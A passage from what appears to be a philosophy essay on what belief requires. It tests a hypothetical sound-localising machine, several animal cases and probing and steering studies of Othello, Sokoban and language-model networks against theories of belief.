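Crane (1988), in *Concepts in Perception*, accepts that there may be two such mechanisms, but asks why the losing inclination doesn't go away. If you are inclined to believe that a friend has forgotten your birthday and then find a card on the doormat, it would be irrational to stay inclined to believe it. But in the waterfall illusion, the rock still seems to move however much evidence we collect. Some inclinations that have nothing to do with perception also persist. After five heads in a row, many people feel that tails is due even if they know that the coin has no memory. That feeling is mildly irrational, though, and seeing the waterfall illusion is not. Crane grants that perception normally inclines us to believe things, but he thinks this shows only that perception generally produces beliefs.

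For the action-guidance view, the main question is whether an inclination to believe can guide action by itself. If it can, then a state with content can guide action without being a belief, and premise 4 is false. A defender of the view should therefore say that experiences guide us only by producing beliefs. Sydney's visual state would then fail premise 2, and premise 4 would not be refuted. The number in version 2 could still be a belief, since it controls the wheels directly. But the virtual tiger is a problem for this proposal too. If people step back from it while knowing it isn't there, either perception guides action without producing a belief or they believe there is a tiger after all.

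### Beliefs about how things look

Kathrin Glüer avoids the contradiction by treating visual experiences as beliefs about how things look. Sydney believes that one line *looks* longer and that the lines *are* equal, and both beliefs are true. *Illusory looks* says that experiences with such contents are very rarely false. The mistakes usually come later, when we judge that things are as they look, so an illusion misleads in the way a true statement can.

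This fits Sydney's case well, since Sydney would readily agree that one line looks longer. It is less obvious that every creature that can see has beliefs about looks. Ghijsen (2020), in *Do looks constitute our perceptual evidence?*, raises this worry about Matthew McGrath's related theory that beliefs about looks justify our ordinary visual beliefs. Animals and small children seem to learn from perception that there is an apple in front of them, but they may not have any beliefs about how apples look.

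Ghijsen illustrates the point with experiments on children. In one from 1988, Alison Gopnik and Peter Graf asked children whether they knew what was in a drawer because they had seen it, been told or worked it out. Three-year-olds did better than chance but much worse than five-year-olds. In another experiment, a child sniffed a swimming pool to show how they had found out that the water was cold. Ghijsen admits this evidence is not conclusive. A child might believe that a ball looks a certain way without being able to say that they learned its colour by looking.

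The theory also makes it harder to explain action. If Alex wants the bigger object and sees that the red one is bigger, he has a reason to choose it. If he believes only that the red one *looks* bigger, he must also take things to be as they look. People who know about illusions can separate how things look from how they are, but an animal that never doubts its senses has no use for that distinction.

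Glüer's proposal gives a worse result for version 2. If +30 meant that the sound *seems* to come from 30° to the right, the number would be true even when the sound was an echo, and the machine could hardly ever be wrong. On most accounts of content, the number is false after an echo. No part of version 2 uses the number as a report about its microphones. Glüer's proposal may be right about Sydney, but it would be a poor way to defend the claim that this machine has beliefs.

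### The puppet's voice

Illusions also affect hearing. When a ventriloquist speaks without moving their lips, the voice seems to come from the puppet's mouth. Ghijsen uses this as an example of how sight influences where we hear a sound, and cites a 2004 study by David Alais and David Burr. The adults in the audience know that puppets can't talk, and if someone asked them to hand a microphone to whoever was speaking, they would hand it to the ventriloquist. As in the Müller-Lyer illusion, their perception conflicts with their belief, because they hear the voice coming from the puppet but believe it comes from the ventriloquist. For a machine that turns towards sounds, this is the form of the problem that matters most.

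Hearing can also change what people feel and see. Ghijsen describes an experiment in which people's skin felt drier to them, like parchment, when researchers altered the sound of their hands rubbing together. In another, people saw a single flash of light as several flashes when they heard several tones. These results are surprising because we are usually unaware that one sense is affecting another.

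The camera in version 4 does something else. It can stop a microphone reading from controlling the wheels, but it doesn't alter the reading. We could build a machine that works more like the ventriloquist's audience. Before storing anything, it would average the camera's angle, θ_c, and the microphones' angle, θ_m, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

θ = w·θ_c + (1 − w)·θ_m

Suppose w is 0.8, the puppet is straight ahead and the ventriloquist is 10° to the right. If the camera picks out the puppet's moving mouth, the machine stores 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2°. It doesn't store 10° anywhere, so it has no reading left to overrule.

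Averaging makes sense when both readings come from the same source and each is slightly inaccurate, but it handles echoes badly. With the person 40° to the left and the echo 30° to the right, the formula gives 0.8 × (−40) + 0.2 × 30 = −26°, where there is nobody. To deal with echoes, a machine has to be able to set a reading aside. A ventriloquist's audience blends sight and sound, but can also set aside the result because they know how ventriloquism works. A second sense therefore doesn't by itself let a machine distinguish how things seem to it from how it takes them to be.

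### Does overruling make a belief?

Version 2 has no such distinction and acts on whatever number it stores. A second clap may replace the number, but the new reading is about a different clap, so it isn't evidence that the old reading was wrong. Nothing in the machine determines whether +30 is like Sydney's visual state or like Sydney's belief.

Version 4 has something like the difference between perceiving and believing, because it can register 30° without turning. The overruled reading is like the way the lines look to Sydney, and the direction that controls the wheels is like what Sydney believes. If the machine also kept a record of rejected readings and used it to find which walls produce echoes, it would be treating +30 as information about what its microphones had registered. That would be something like one of Glüer's beliefs about how things look, or in this case sound.

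This second layer may be what turns a reading into a belief. Helton's condition supports the idea, since version 4 can reject a direction because of contrary evidence and version 2 can't. Crane's comparison of the senses to a thermometer also supports it. A thermometer can indicate that it is 70 degrees without having the concept of a degree, and the contents of its states don't make it a believer. Similarly, we breathe because our lungs expand and contract, but the lungs themselves don't breathe. We might then say that the microphones in version 4 supply a reading and the machine as a whole accepts or rejects it, while version 2 is little more than a thermometer. Crane would require more, because he thinks a believer must have concepts.

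On Byrne's view, the second layer only helps us tell belief from perception. A lizard that always accepts what it sees would have beliefs but lack our ability to hold some of them back. We notice the difference between perceiving and believing when they conflict, but a creature in which they never conflict could still have beliefs.

We can test these views by changing the machine. Suppose somebody claps in plain view, 30° to the right. Version 4 checks the reading, accepts it and turns. If we then disconnect the camera and the map, and somebody claps again from the same direction, the machine stores the same number and makes the same turn. If the second layer is necessary for belief, the machine had a belief about where the first clap came from but not about where the second did. Helton could accept this result, even though the number has the same effect both times, because evidence from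 the camera could have stopped the first turn, but no evidence could have stopped the second.

Suppose instead that we add a second layer to version 2 that compares every reading with a blank map and always accepts the reading. Like version 4, this machine has one place for readings and another for accepted readings, but the check never makes any difference. It would be very surprising if this useless layer gave the machine its first belief. So if the second layer in version 4 matters, it must be because it lets other information affect how the machine responds to a sound.

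This makes it easier to accept Byrne's view of animals without extending it to version 2. The bees he discusses may be unable to doubt what they see, but they can learn their way through a maze, so what they perceive at one time can affect how they respond later. Version 2 can't doubt its microphones either, and it has no other information relevant to the number it has stored.

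## What belief may require beyond guiding action

If premise 4 is true, version 1 has beliefs as long as its voltage represents something. Few philosophers would accept this, but they disagree about what is missing. Some think a believer must be able to learn. Others think it must be able to use the same information in different ways, draw inferences from it, or recombine its parts into new thoughts. Schwitzgebel thinks having a belief depends on the whole range of things a believer tends to do, think and feel. Which versions of the machine have beliefs depends on which of these conditions is right, so we need to check each version against each condition.

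### Registering and learning

A hungry animal doesn't do just anything that would get it food. Bennett (1983) points out in *Cognitive ethology* that he could decide to feed an animal only if it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession, and that it wouldn't do this unless he somehow let it know. To explain the animal's behavior by its goal, we have to say that it does whatever it *has the information* will get it food. Bennett calls having such information "registration". In this sense, the number in version 2 registers that a turn of 30° to the right will leave the machine facing the source, which is roughly the claim about it in premises 1 and 2.

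Bennett treats belief as a special kind of registration that differs from the rest in degree. In *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976), he took the difference to be largely a capacity to learn. A dog that runs to its bowl whenever somebody opens a tin will eventually stop if the bowl is always empty, but version 2 will keep turning towards the same echo. None of the four versions learns from its mistakes, so none of them has beliefs by this standard.

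By 1983 Bennett thought he had probably not got the difference right, and that it mattered less than a good account of registration. He also made a remark that counts against a simple learning condition. If an animal makes a certain movement whenever it smells a certain chemical, we can explain the movement without mentioning beliefs, and Bennett thinks this is so whether the animal was born with the connection or learned it. We could add a circuit to version 2 that checks the machine's aim after each turn and corrects its figure for the distance between the microphones. The machine would then learn to turn more accurately, but the delay would still explain every turn, and it would be odd if this small correction gave the machine its first belief.

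Bennett thinks we don't need beliefs to explain behavior when a single mechanism covers every case, as with the chameleon and its tongue. In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990), he therefore puts more weight on the variety of an animal's evidence. In *How to read minds in behavior* (1991), he describes an animal that gives the same cry in response to dozens of different sights, sounds and smells. If these have nothing in common except that each gives the animal evidence of a predator, we may say it thinks a predator is nearby.

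Responding to many kinds of evidence may not be enough for belief either. A fire alarm could have detectors for smoke, heat, carbon monoxide and many other things, all connected to one bell, but a list of the detectors would explain every ring. An animal that keeps learning new signs of predators has no fixed list, so we explain more by saying that it thinks there is a predator than by listing the signs it has used so far. Learning therefore matters indirectly, because it can extend the range of evidence an animal responds to.

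Versions 1 to 3 fail this test because the delay between the microphones explains their behavior in every case. Version 4 can locate a person by sound or sight, and it takes the walls into account. But Bennett allows that even two or three mechanical explanations together might be preferable to one that mentions goals and information, so version 4 is at best a borderline case.

### Describing and directing at once

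We had trouble deciding whether the number in version 2 was a report that the sound was on the right or an instruction to turn that way. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, suggests that many simple representations are both. When a hen finds food, she calls and her chicks come running. If the call acts on the chicks directly and has no other function, it both describes the situation (there is food here) and directs the chicks (come and eat). Millikan named such representations after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

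Millikan thinks representations that describe a situation and direct action at once are more primitive than pure descriptions and pure instructions. An animal can use a pure description only by combining it with a goal, which takes at least a simple form of practical inference. Millikan counts beliefs as descriptions. A person's belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can help her stay dry, but it can also help her work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella.

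Storing a representation for later doesn't make it a belief. There is evidence that bees mark the position of nectar on an inner map after following another bee's dance. Millikan says that if a bee only ever uses the mark to fly to the nectar and collect it, the mark is still a pushmi-pullyu representation. The number in version 2 seems to be the same kind of representation. It describes where the sound is and directs the machine to turn there, and either function can fail without the other. After an echo, the machine makes the turn although the description is false, and if we jam the wheels after a clap from the right, the machine doesn't make the turn although the description is true.

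The philosopher of biology Kim Sterelny describes beliefs as representations that are "relevant to many possible actions, but functionally specific to none". Starzak and Newen adopt this idea in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals* and call such representations decoupled, because no single response is built into them. For example, if Harry believes that the sun is shining, he may go to the beach if he wants a tan or stay at home if he is worried about skin cancer, so we can't predict what he will do from the belief alone. By contrast, some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest when they smell oleic acid. Once we know that an ant has registered the smell, we know more or less what it will do next, and Starzak and Newen see no reason to say that it believes its nestmate is dead.

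The piping plover, a small shorebird, is a less obvious case. When a predator approaches its nest on foot, the plover pretends to have a broken wing, lures the predator away and then flies off. It can learn that particular people who have come close without attacking are not dangerous. But once it has identified something as a predator in this situation, the display is all it does. Learning changes what sets off the display but doesn't give the bird any other way to use the information. This is another reason to think that learning is not enough for belief.

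Bennett's example of the animal with a single cry is an objection to the view that belief requires decoupling. Bennett thinks that if the animal responds to varied evidence of a predator, we have good enough reason to say it believes one is nearby, even though its response is always the same. Someone who requires decoupling could reply that the cry comes from a pushmi-pullyu representation with many possible causes.

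The two sides may be answering different questions. The variety of the evidence is a reason to think the animal's state is about predators, not just shapes or smells. But it doesn't show that the state is a belief that there is a predator rather than an instruction to cry out when there is one. To tell these apart, we need to see the same state lead to different actions when the animal's goals or other information change. If that is right, premise 4 is too permissive as it stands. Version 2 has a state that represents something and guides action, but we have no more reason to call it a belief than an instruction.

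In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga raises a problem for Millikan's way of drawing the line. Theories like Millikan's explain content by function. Artiga argues that if we combine their central claims with the claim that simple representations are pushmi-pullyu, meaning that they both describe and direct, then all representations are pushmi-pullyu, including human beliefs. Even if we accept this, a state with one fixed use still differs from one that combines with separate goals. Version 3 has the second kind of state and version 2 does not, whatever we say about their contents.

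### Can a state be partly a belief?

In version 3, the number can lead the machine to approach a sound, flee from it or film it. We could say that the number is decoupled, since its effect depends on a separate goal. But we could also describe version 3 as three simpler machines that share a memory, with a switch to choose between them. We could test which description is better by giving the machine a new goal, such as keeping the sound on its left. If it has a general procedure for goals of this kind, it can use the same number straight away, whereas if each goal has its own wiring, an engineer will have to add a fourth circuit. Starzak and Newen recommend a similar test of whether animals can use what they have learned in new kinds of behaviour.

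Scrub-jays are an example of partial decoupling. In experiments by Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson, the birds hid both worms and peanuts. A few hours later, they preferred to search for the worms. After several days, birds that had learned that worms go bad searched for the peanuts instead. Their memories don't make them act immediately, and what they do depends on how long ago they hid the food. But these memories may only ever be used for recovering food. Starzak and Newen, who discuss the limits of such memories, think we should recognise both the flexibility and the limits rather than insist on a simple yes or no.

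They propose three criteria for belief:

1. The creature has informational states that are sufficiently decoupled from its motivation and can combine with other information and with different goals.
2. These states have some structure, typically with parts that stand for objects, properties or substances.
3. The creature is sensitive to new information, can group information about the same object or kind of situation, and can adjust its states when it gets new evidence.

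Starzak and Newen think some rats meet their criteria for belief. Rats in a maze with eight arms can learn that if there is ordinary food in the second arm in the morning, there will be chocolate in the seventh at midday. This requires them to combine information about the kind of food, the place and the time of day. They can also learn new combinations quickly and treat one maze as two separate systems of three arms, with two arms left over. Starzak and Newen conclude that a rat that finds the ordinary food in the morning can believe there will be chocolate later.

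On this view, a state can be more or less belief-like because it can meet the criteria to different degrees. Even one animal's states can differ in this respect. Vervet monkeys, for example, respond to eagles, snakes and leopards with a specific kind of escape for each, but they can use information about social relations in many ways.

Starzak and Newen report that, for Carruthers, a belief must be *fully* decoupled from motivation, and species differ in flexibility because of their working memory, not because their states are more or less like beliefs. Starzak and Newen think it more plausible that decoupling evolved gradually than that animals went straight from fully coupled to fully decoupled states. They also point out that human beliefs come with typical dispositions to act, so complete decoupling from behaviour may be a misleading ideal.

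The evolutionary argument doesn't apply to machines, because an engineer can easily separate a number from a goal. In version 3, the number contains no instruction and the goal is stored elsewhere, so on one reading the two are already fully decoupled. If Carruthers's condition is enough for belief, a very simple machine might therefore have beliefs. Starzak and Newen's criteria are harder for version 3 to meet, because it produces no new behaviour and has almost no way of handling new evidence. Version 4 comes closer to meeting them, since it can combine a microphone reading with the map and the camera as well as with its goal.

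A defender of premise 4 might say that even version 1 has a belief to a very small degree. But a state can be a little belief-like without being a belief, just as water at 5°C has a temperature without being slightly warm. Starzak and Newen would also object, because they say that if frogs turned out to have beliefs, it should be big news, not the result of redefining the word.

### Connections with other beliefs

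Suppose Sydney hears a clap 30° to the right. The sound reaches the right ear about a quarter of a millisecond before the left, and part of Sydney's auditory system registers the delay. On most accounts this state has content, and it helps guide the turn of Sydney's head. Yet Sydney surely doesn't believe that the delay was a quarter of a millisecond. Suppose a friend promises Sydney £10 if the delay was longer than a fifth of a millisecond. Sydney can't work out that the friend owes the money, although the necessary information is in Sydney's brain.

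In 1978 Stich used the term "subdoxastic" for states like this, which help to produce beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. He said that we typically have no conscious access to them and that they are largely isolated from inference. A belief can combine with almost any other belief to produce a new one, whereas the registered delay contributes to hearing where the clap came from and to little else. Isolation from inference is the more useful test here, since we can apply it to the machine without knowing whether it is conscious.

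The comparison with Sydney isn't quite fair to version 2, however. The registered delay is isolated from Sydney's many *beliefs*, but version 2 may have nothing else for its number to be isolated from. A defender could say that the delay isn't Sydney's belief because a later state, the belief about where the clap came from, functions better as one, while version 2 has nothing better than its number. But then whichever state came closest to functioning as a belief would count as one, however badly it did so, including the bent metal strip in an old thermostat.

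It is also hard to say how many connections a belief needs. Davidson thought a belief about anything required "endless true beliefs about that matter", whereas Stich allowed that a creature could have far fewer beliefs than we do. Even human beliefs may be poorly connected. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, describes a driver who steers into her driveway without hesitation but couldn't say where she starts to turn, or by how much. He calls this modularized believing, because her dispositions match those of a believer only in a narrow area of practical skill. It seems reasonable to say that she knows where to turn, so it is too strict to require that a belief be usable in every inference.

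Version 3 combines its number with a goal to produce an action, but doesn't combine it with other information to produce more information. Version 4 does something closer to inference when it uses the position of the wall and the direction of the sound to work out that the sound must be an echo. The map entry may not have to be a belief already for this to connect the reading with another belief. The two could qualify together, just as two people can become neighbours on the same day without either having been a neighbour first. The connections are still very limited. Version 4 can't use the position of the wall to work out, for example, that the room is too small for a party.

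In *Mindedness*, Aguilera Dreyse (2013) argues that several proposed marks of a mind, including Dretske's appeal to learning and Bermúdez's appeal to simple forms of inference, are too easy to meet. The reason given is that artefacts we have no reason to credit with minds meet them too. This will persuade only someone who already agrees about the artefacts, and a defender of premise 4 need not agree. Aguilera Dreyse's own proposal starts from the idea that psychological explanations apply to whole agents and not to their parts. That would explain why the registered delay isn't something Sydney believes. But version 2 has so few parts that it is hard to say what the whole would add to the circuit that stores the number.

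### Recombining the parts of a thought

Evans proposed the generality constraint, which is that anyone who can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* can also think that *a* is *G*. For example, if you can think that Sydney is tired and that the flatmate is hungry, you can also think that Sydney is hungry. Evans reasoned that thinking about Sydney and thinking about being hungry are separate abilities, each of which we can use in other thoughts. Someone who could think that the flatmate was hungry, but couldn't think this of anybody else, would not seem to understand what hunger was.

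Version 2 meets the constraint only trivially. It can represent the source of a sound as being at 30° or at −40°, but the source is the only object it can represent, so there is no second object *b* to recombine these properties with. Evans clearly had in mind thinkers that can think about at least two objects and attribute at least two properties to them, which excludes versions 1 to 3.

Whether version 4 meets the constraint depends on how it stores its information. Suppose its map records the distances to walls, and it stores the directions of people somewhere else. It can then represent that a wall is one metre away and that a person is on the left, but not that the person is one metre away. If it marks people and walls on the same map, it can represent this too, and it meets the constraint for a small range of thoughts without needing sentences.

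The full constraint may be too demanding for animals. A monkey might use what it knows about its relatives in many different ways but be unable to combine it with what it knows about eagles. It would be harsh to conclude that the monkey believed nothing about its relatives. Starzak and Newen require only that a creature can represent one object as having different properties and different objects as having the same property. Alex the parrot could do this, since he could identify an object's colour, shape and material.

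*The Lower Bounds of Belief* (2026), a short conference abstract, presents belief as a natural kind, like gold or water, whose nature we discover rather than simply decide. It suggests two marks for recognising belief in other species. At least some of an animal's representations should have a language-like structure, and the animal should form, store and update them in ways similar to humans. For example, people often change their attitudes to reduce conflict between them, as when they value something more because they worked hard for it, and researchers have observed similar effects in other species. The abstract also mentions tentative evidence that bees have abstract representations, and concludes that belief is probably widespread but has no sharp lower limit.

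One objection to measuring other minds against the human one is that other creatures could have beliefs that work differently from ours. The abstract answers that humans are the best understood example and that we can revise the standard as we learn more about other animals. This is a sensible way to begin research, but it assumes that human beliefs form a natural kind. If they don't, an animal's similarity to humans may not show whether it has beliefs.

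Language-like structure would also be easy to add to the machine. Version 2 could store the words "source at 30 degrees right" and have a circuit convert them into the same turn. The machine would behave exactly as before, so it would be surprising if the new format gave it a belief it had lacked. The second mark is harder to imitate. Version 4 replaces a direction when the camera contradicts it, but this is only a small part of how people form, keep and revise their beliefs. On this proposal, all four versions probably fall short of having beliefs, even if the limit is fuzzy.

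### What a believer tends to do, think and feel

Schwitzgebel compares belief to a personality trait, and doesn't think it depends on any particular inner structure. A hot-tempered person is quick to get angry, slow to calm down, easily frustrated and so on. Similarly, each belief has a stereotype, a cluster of dispositions that we associate with it. These include dispositions to act and to have conscious experiences, as well as cognitive ones, such as a tendency to draw conclusions. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. A person has the belief if they match enough of the stereotype in the ways that matter for the purpose at hand.

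Failing to act as a believer typically would doesn't always count against having the belief. If Joe doesn't offer his guest a beer because he is stingy, or because speaking would set off a bomb, he may still believe there is beer in his fridge. Other failures leave a person somewhere between believing and not believing. Geraldine sincerely denies that her son smokes marijuana, but she gets suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. Schwitzgebel says that once we know all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

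Schwitzgebel argues in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* that inner structure is secondary because, when we care what people believe, we care about what they will do, feel and infer. If we reserved the word "belief" for creatures built like us, we would soon need another word for what we share with an alien like Rudolfo, the tax lawyer.

Some philosophers, including Quilty-Dunn, object that this view is unscientific, since a science of belief should study the structures that produce behaviour. Schwitzgebel is happy for scientists to study them, but says that the result would be a science of humans or of mammals, not of belief in general. This seems a fair answer about the definition of belief. But inner structure can still be good evidence about dispositions. For example, because we have version 2's circuit diagram, we know what it would do in situations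 it has never been in.

If belief depends on dispositions, adding a second layer that accepts every reading can't give version 2 a belief, because it doesn't change what the machine is disposed to do. This gives a clear answer to the puzzle from the discussion of illusions. Premise 1 also becomes less important, since a machine could match the stereotype whether or not we could find a representation inside it.

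But none of the four versions comes close to matching the stereotype for believing that a sound comes from the right. Version 1 does little more than turn right. Version 4 can also approach or flee, and can change course when the camera detects somebody on the left, but it can't wonder who clapped or feel surprised to find nobody there. Schwitzgebel says that something with no conscious experience could at best be an in-between case of a believer. If version 4 isn't conscious, as nearly everyone would assume, it is at most an in-between case, and it has so few of the other dispositions that even calling it that is generous.

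A defender could object that we are judging the machine by a human stereotype. We don't expect a dog to say where the sound came from. Starzak and Newen think we already allow for the kind of creature when we attribute a belief. A three-year-old can believe that Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow without knowing what an uncle is, and the belief explains why she starts painting him a picture. But if we always lowered the standard to fit the creature, version 1 would pass easily, since it does everything we could expect of a machine with its wiring. There has to be some minimum that doesn't depend on the creature, and Starzak and Newen's three criteria are an attempt to state one.

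The table shows how the machine does on each condition, assuming that it has no abilities beyond those already described.

| Condition for belief | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from its mistakes | No | No | No | No |
| Responds to varied evidence of the same thing | No | No | No | Borderline |
| Has a state decoupled from any one response | No | No | Slightly | Partly |
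| Connects the state with other information by inference | No | No | No | Slightly |
| Recombines the parts of what it represents | No | No | No | Only if people and walls share a map |
| Has language-like representations and updates them as humans do | No | No | No | No |
| Matches the behavioural, cognitive and conscious profile of a believer | No | No | No | In-between at best |

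## Game-playing networks, robots and language models

We know what every part of the sound-turning machine does because we designed it. An artificial neural network is harder to understand because engineers choose only its general layout. Training sets the strengths of its many connections, and nobody decides in advance what each one will do. When the network receives an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. If the network has anything like the number in version 2's memory, it must be somewhere in these lists.

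Networks that play board games are easier to test for beliefs than language models. Game-playing networks can't mislead us by sounding human, and we can compare what they seem to represent with the actual board.

### Reading a state and changing it

To find out what a network represents, researchers train a probe, a second and much smaller program that takes the activations as its input. Suppose they want to know whether a network represents a certain square as empty, black or white. They record the activations in thousands of positions, train the probe to give the right answer for each, and then test it on new positions. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has a list of weights w_k for each possible answer k. It multiplies each activation in the list h by the matching weight and adds up the results:

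score_k = w_k · h

The probe's answer is the one with the highest score. This is like finding version 2's memory by clapping in different places, but with hundreds of numbers at once.

If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about the board, but the network may not use it. Suppose the circuit that measures the delay in version 2 gets warmer when the delay is longer. A thermometer taped to the circuit would let us read off the delay, but warming the circuit with a hairdryer wouldn't turn the wheels. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe another way a probe can mislead us. The activations might contain only the list of moves so far, and the probe might have learned the rules during its own training and computed the board from those moves.

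A stronger test is to change the activations so that the probe gives a different answer, and then see whether the network's behaviour changes to suit. With a linear probe, researchers can add a multiple of w_k to the activations, which raises the score of answer k:

h′ = h + γ·w_k

Here γ sets the size of the change. Reading the state gives evidence about premise 1, that an internal state represents something, and changing the state gives evidence about premise 2, that it guides action.

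### A network that predicts Othello moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran both tests on a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns to put discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network had the same design as a language model, but its vocabulary was just the 60 squares on which players can put a disc. The researchers trained it on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board.

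The trained network's top prediction was illegal in only 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. The trained network can't have been relying on memory alone, because the team trained another one without the games that begin with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games, and it still made errors in only 0.02% of cases.

At the best layer, the probes had an error rate of 1.7% per square, compared with about 26% for similar probes on an untrained network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to finding that someone who has been calling out legal moves for your Othello game has also laid out two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches your board.

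Li and colleagues then changed the network's activations in 1,000 test positions so that the probe classified one square differently, the equivalent of swapping one of the seeds. They took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, and counted each illegal move included and each legal move missing as an error. Changing the activations reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could produce the altered board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

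The researchers had to repeat the change at several layers. In one example, they changed a disc at one layer and the next layer changed it back, presumably because it still had access to the unaltered record of moves. This is slightly like version 4 rejecting an echo, since in both cases other information can correct the state. But the network was only recalculating the board from the same list of moves, and had no second source of evidence.

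These probes were nonlinear, so they could do more calculation of their own than a weighted sum. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore raises the worry that the probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes could read the board too. Such probes had reached only about 75% accuracy at telling black discs from white. When the researchers used them instead to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99.6%. By adding a single list of numbers at each layer, they could change a disc's owner in the network's representation as effectively as Li and colleagues had, with an average of 0.10 errors.

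The difference between "black" and "mine" is like the difference between "to the north" and "to the right". If we know whose turn it is, we can work out the board from either description, but only one matches how the network stores it. For premise 3, this means an observer may be able to specify roughly what a state represents before finding the most natural terms for it.

The represented board doesn't seem to explain all the network's predictions. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, the network sometimes computed the full set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and that this became more common towards the end. The network may use shortcuts when few squares are empty. Changing the represented board still changed the predictions in these late positions, so the network apparently combines the board with other methods.

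Later work suggests that the original result was not peculiar to one network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retests the idea on seven families of models and reports more direct evidence for it. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. A probe trained to read the network's representation of the board in ordinary Othello could also be used to alter that representation in the other game, almost as effectively as a probe trained on that game. When a list of moves was legal in both games, the researchers could control which game's rules the network applied by changing an internal signal.

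### Can the network use the board for anything else?

Nanda and colleagues describe their experiment as altering the model's "belief state". The network meets some of the conditions we have discussed. It can represent any square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and it makes suitable predictions even for combinations that could never occur in play. This comes close to what Evans asked for, if we treat the squares as objects and their states as properties, although the range of thoughts is tiny. The network also learned to represent the board, whereas an engineer gave version 2 its number.

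But a person who believes there is a white disc in the corner can use that belief in many ways, such as to plan an attack, describe the game to a friend or count the white discs. The network was trained only to list legal moves. Chawla and colleagues' networks apply two sets of rules, but they still use both to predict moves.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether such networks use the board when they learn something new. They randomly labelled each board 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few examples, and looked at how it labelled other lists of moves. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and often different labels to lists that lead to different boards. They found instead that the networks tended to group boards by which moves were legal next, so two different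 boards with the same legal moves would tend to get the same label.

They found something similar with a network that predicted the orbits of planets very accurately. When they trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and the law changed with the sample of data.

These results don't contradict the earlier ones. A network can represent the board, use that representation to work out which moves are legal, and then rely on the list of legal moves when it gets a new task. The representation would be rather like the delay that Sydney's auditory system registers, which has only one use. If a belief must be available for many purposes, this is a reason to deny that the network has beliefs about the board. The action-guidance view still counts the representation as a belief if predicting a move is an action. That is a rather generous use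 of "action", since the network isn't trying to win and its predictions don't change any actual board.

### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid with walls and pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that had learned to play on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes. The network learned from rewards over 250 million moves and had no built-in model of what its moves would lead to.

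The researchers used probes to look for two things in the network's activations for each square: whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether the player would push a box off it and which way. The network has 32 activations for each square at each layer. The smallest probes used only these to choose among five possible answers, so they had just 160 weights. They did far better than probes that received the board itself, which suggests that the network had already computed most of the answer.

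When the researchers drew the probes' answers as arrows on the grid, the arrows tended to form routes from boxes to targets. Some routes led through a place where a box couldn't go, and after a few more rounds of computation the arrows took a longer way round. The researchers also made the network wait five moves before acting, and during the wait the arrows became better predictions of its later moves.

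To see whether the arrows guided the network, Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short route and a long one. They changed the activations to indicate that the player would never use the squares on the short route, and added an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted a change as successful only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. With walking routes, these changes succeeded in 90% to 99% of puzzles, depending on the layer, while random changes of about the same size succeeded in roughly 30%. With routes for boxes, the changes succeeded in 56%, 73% and 81% of puzzles at the three layers, compared with 32%, 31% and 4% for random changes. The evidence is strong for walking and weaker for boxes, especially at the first layer.

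It is less clear that the arrows are beliefs. An arrow pointing right could be a prediction that the next box on that square will go right, like an entry on the detective's list, or a decision to push it right, like an entry on the shopper's. When the researchers changed the arrows, the network followed the new ones instead of changing them back to match what it would otherwise have done. That makes the arrows look more like intentions, although a person who intends to take the long way home usually also believes that they will.

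The states that carry information about where the walls, boxes and targets are make better candidates for beliefs. The arrows change when a wall blocks the way, and the same box may go left in one puzzle and right in another because the target is in a different place. So the network can combine information about the box with information about the target to produce different actions, which versions 1 and 2 of our machine can't do. But the network always has the same goal, and Bush and colleagues tested states that represent its future movements rather than where things are now. Their results are evidence of planning, but only indirect evidence of belief.

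Unlike version 2, the network meets Dretske's condition for having content of its own, at least on a simple reading, because rewards strengthened the links between its states and the moves that led to success.

### What language models represent

A large language model is a network trained to predict the next token, usually a word or part of a word. In its basic form it has no senses and only assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. A chatbot repeatedly picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Unlike our machine, it can put the supposed content of its beliefs into words. But it could produce the words "the sound comes from the right" because they are common in its training text, without any other state that represents where the sound comes from.

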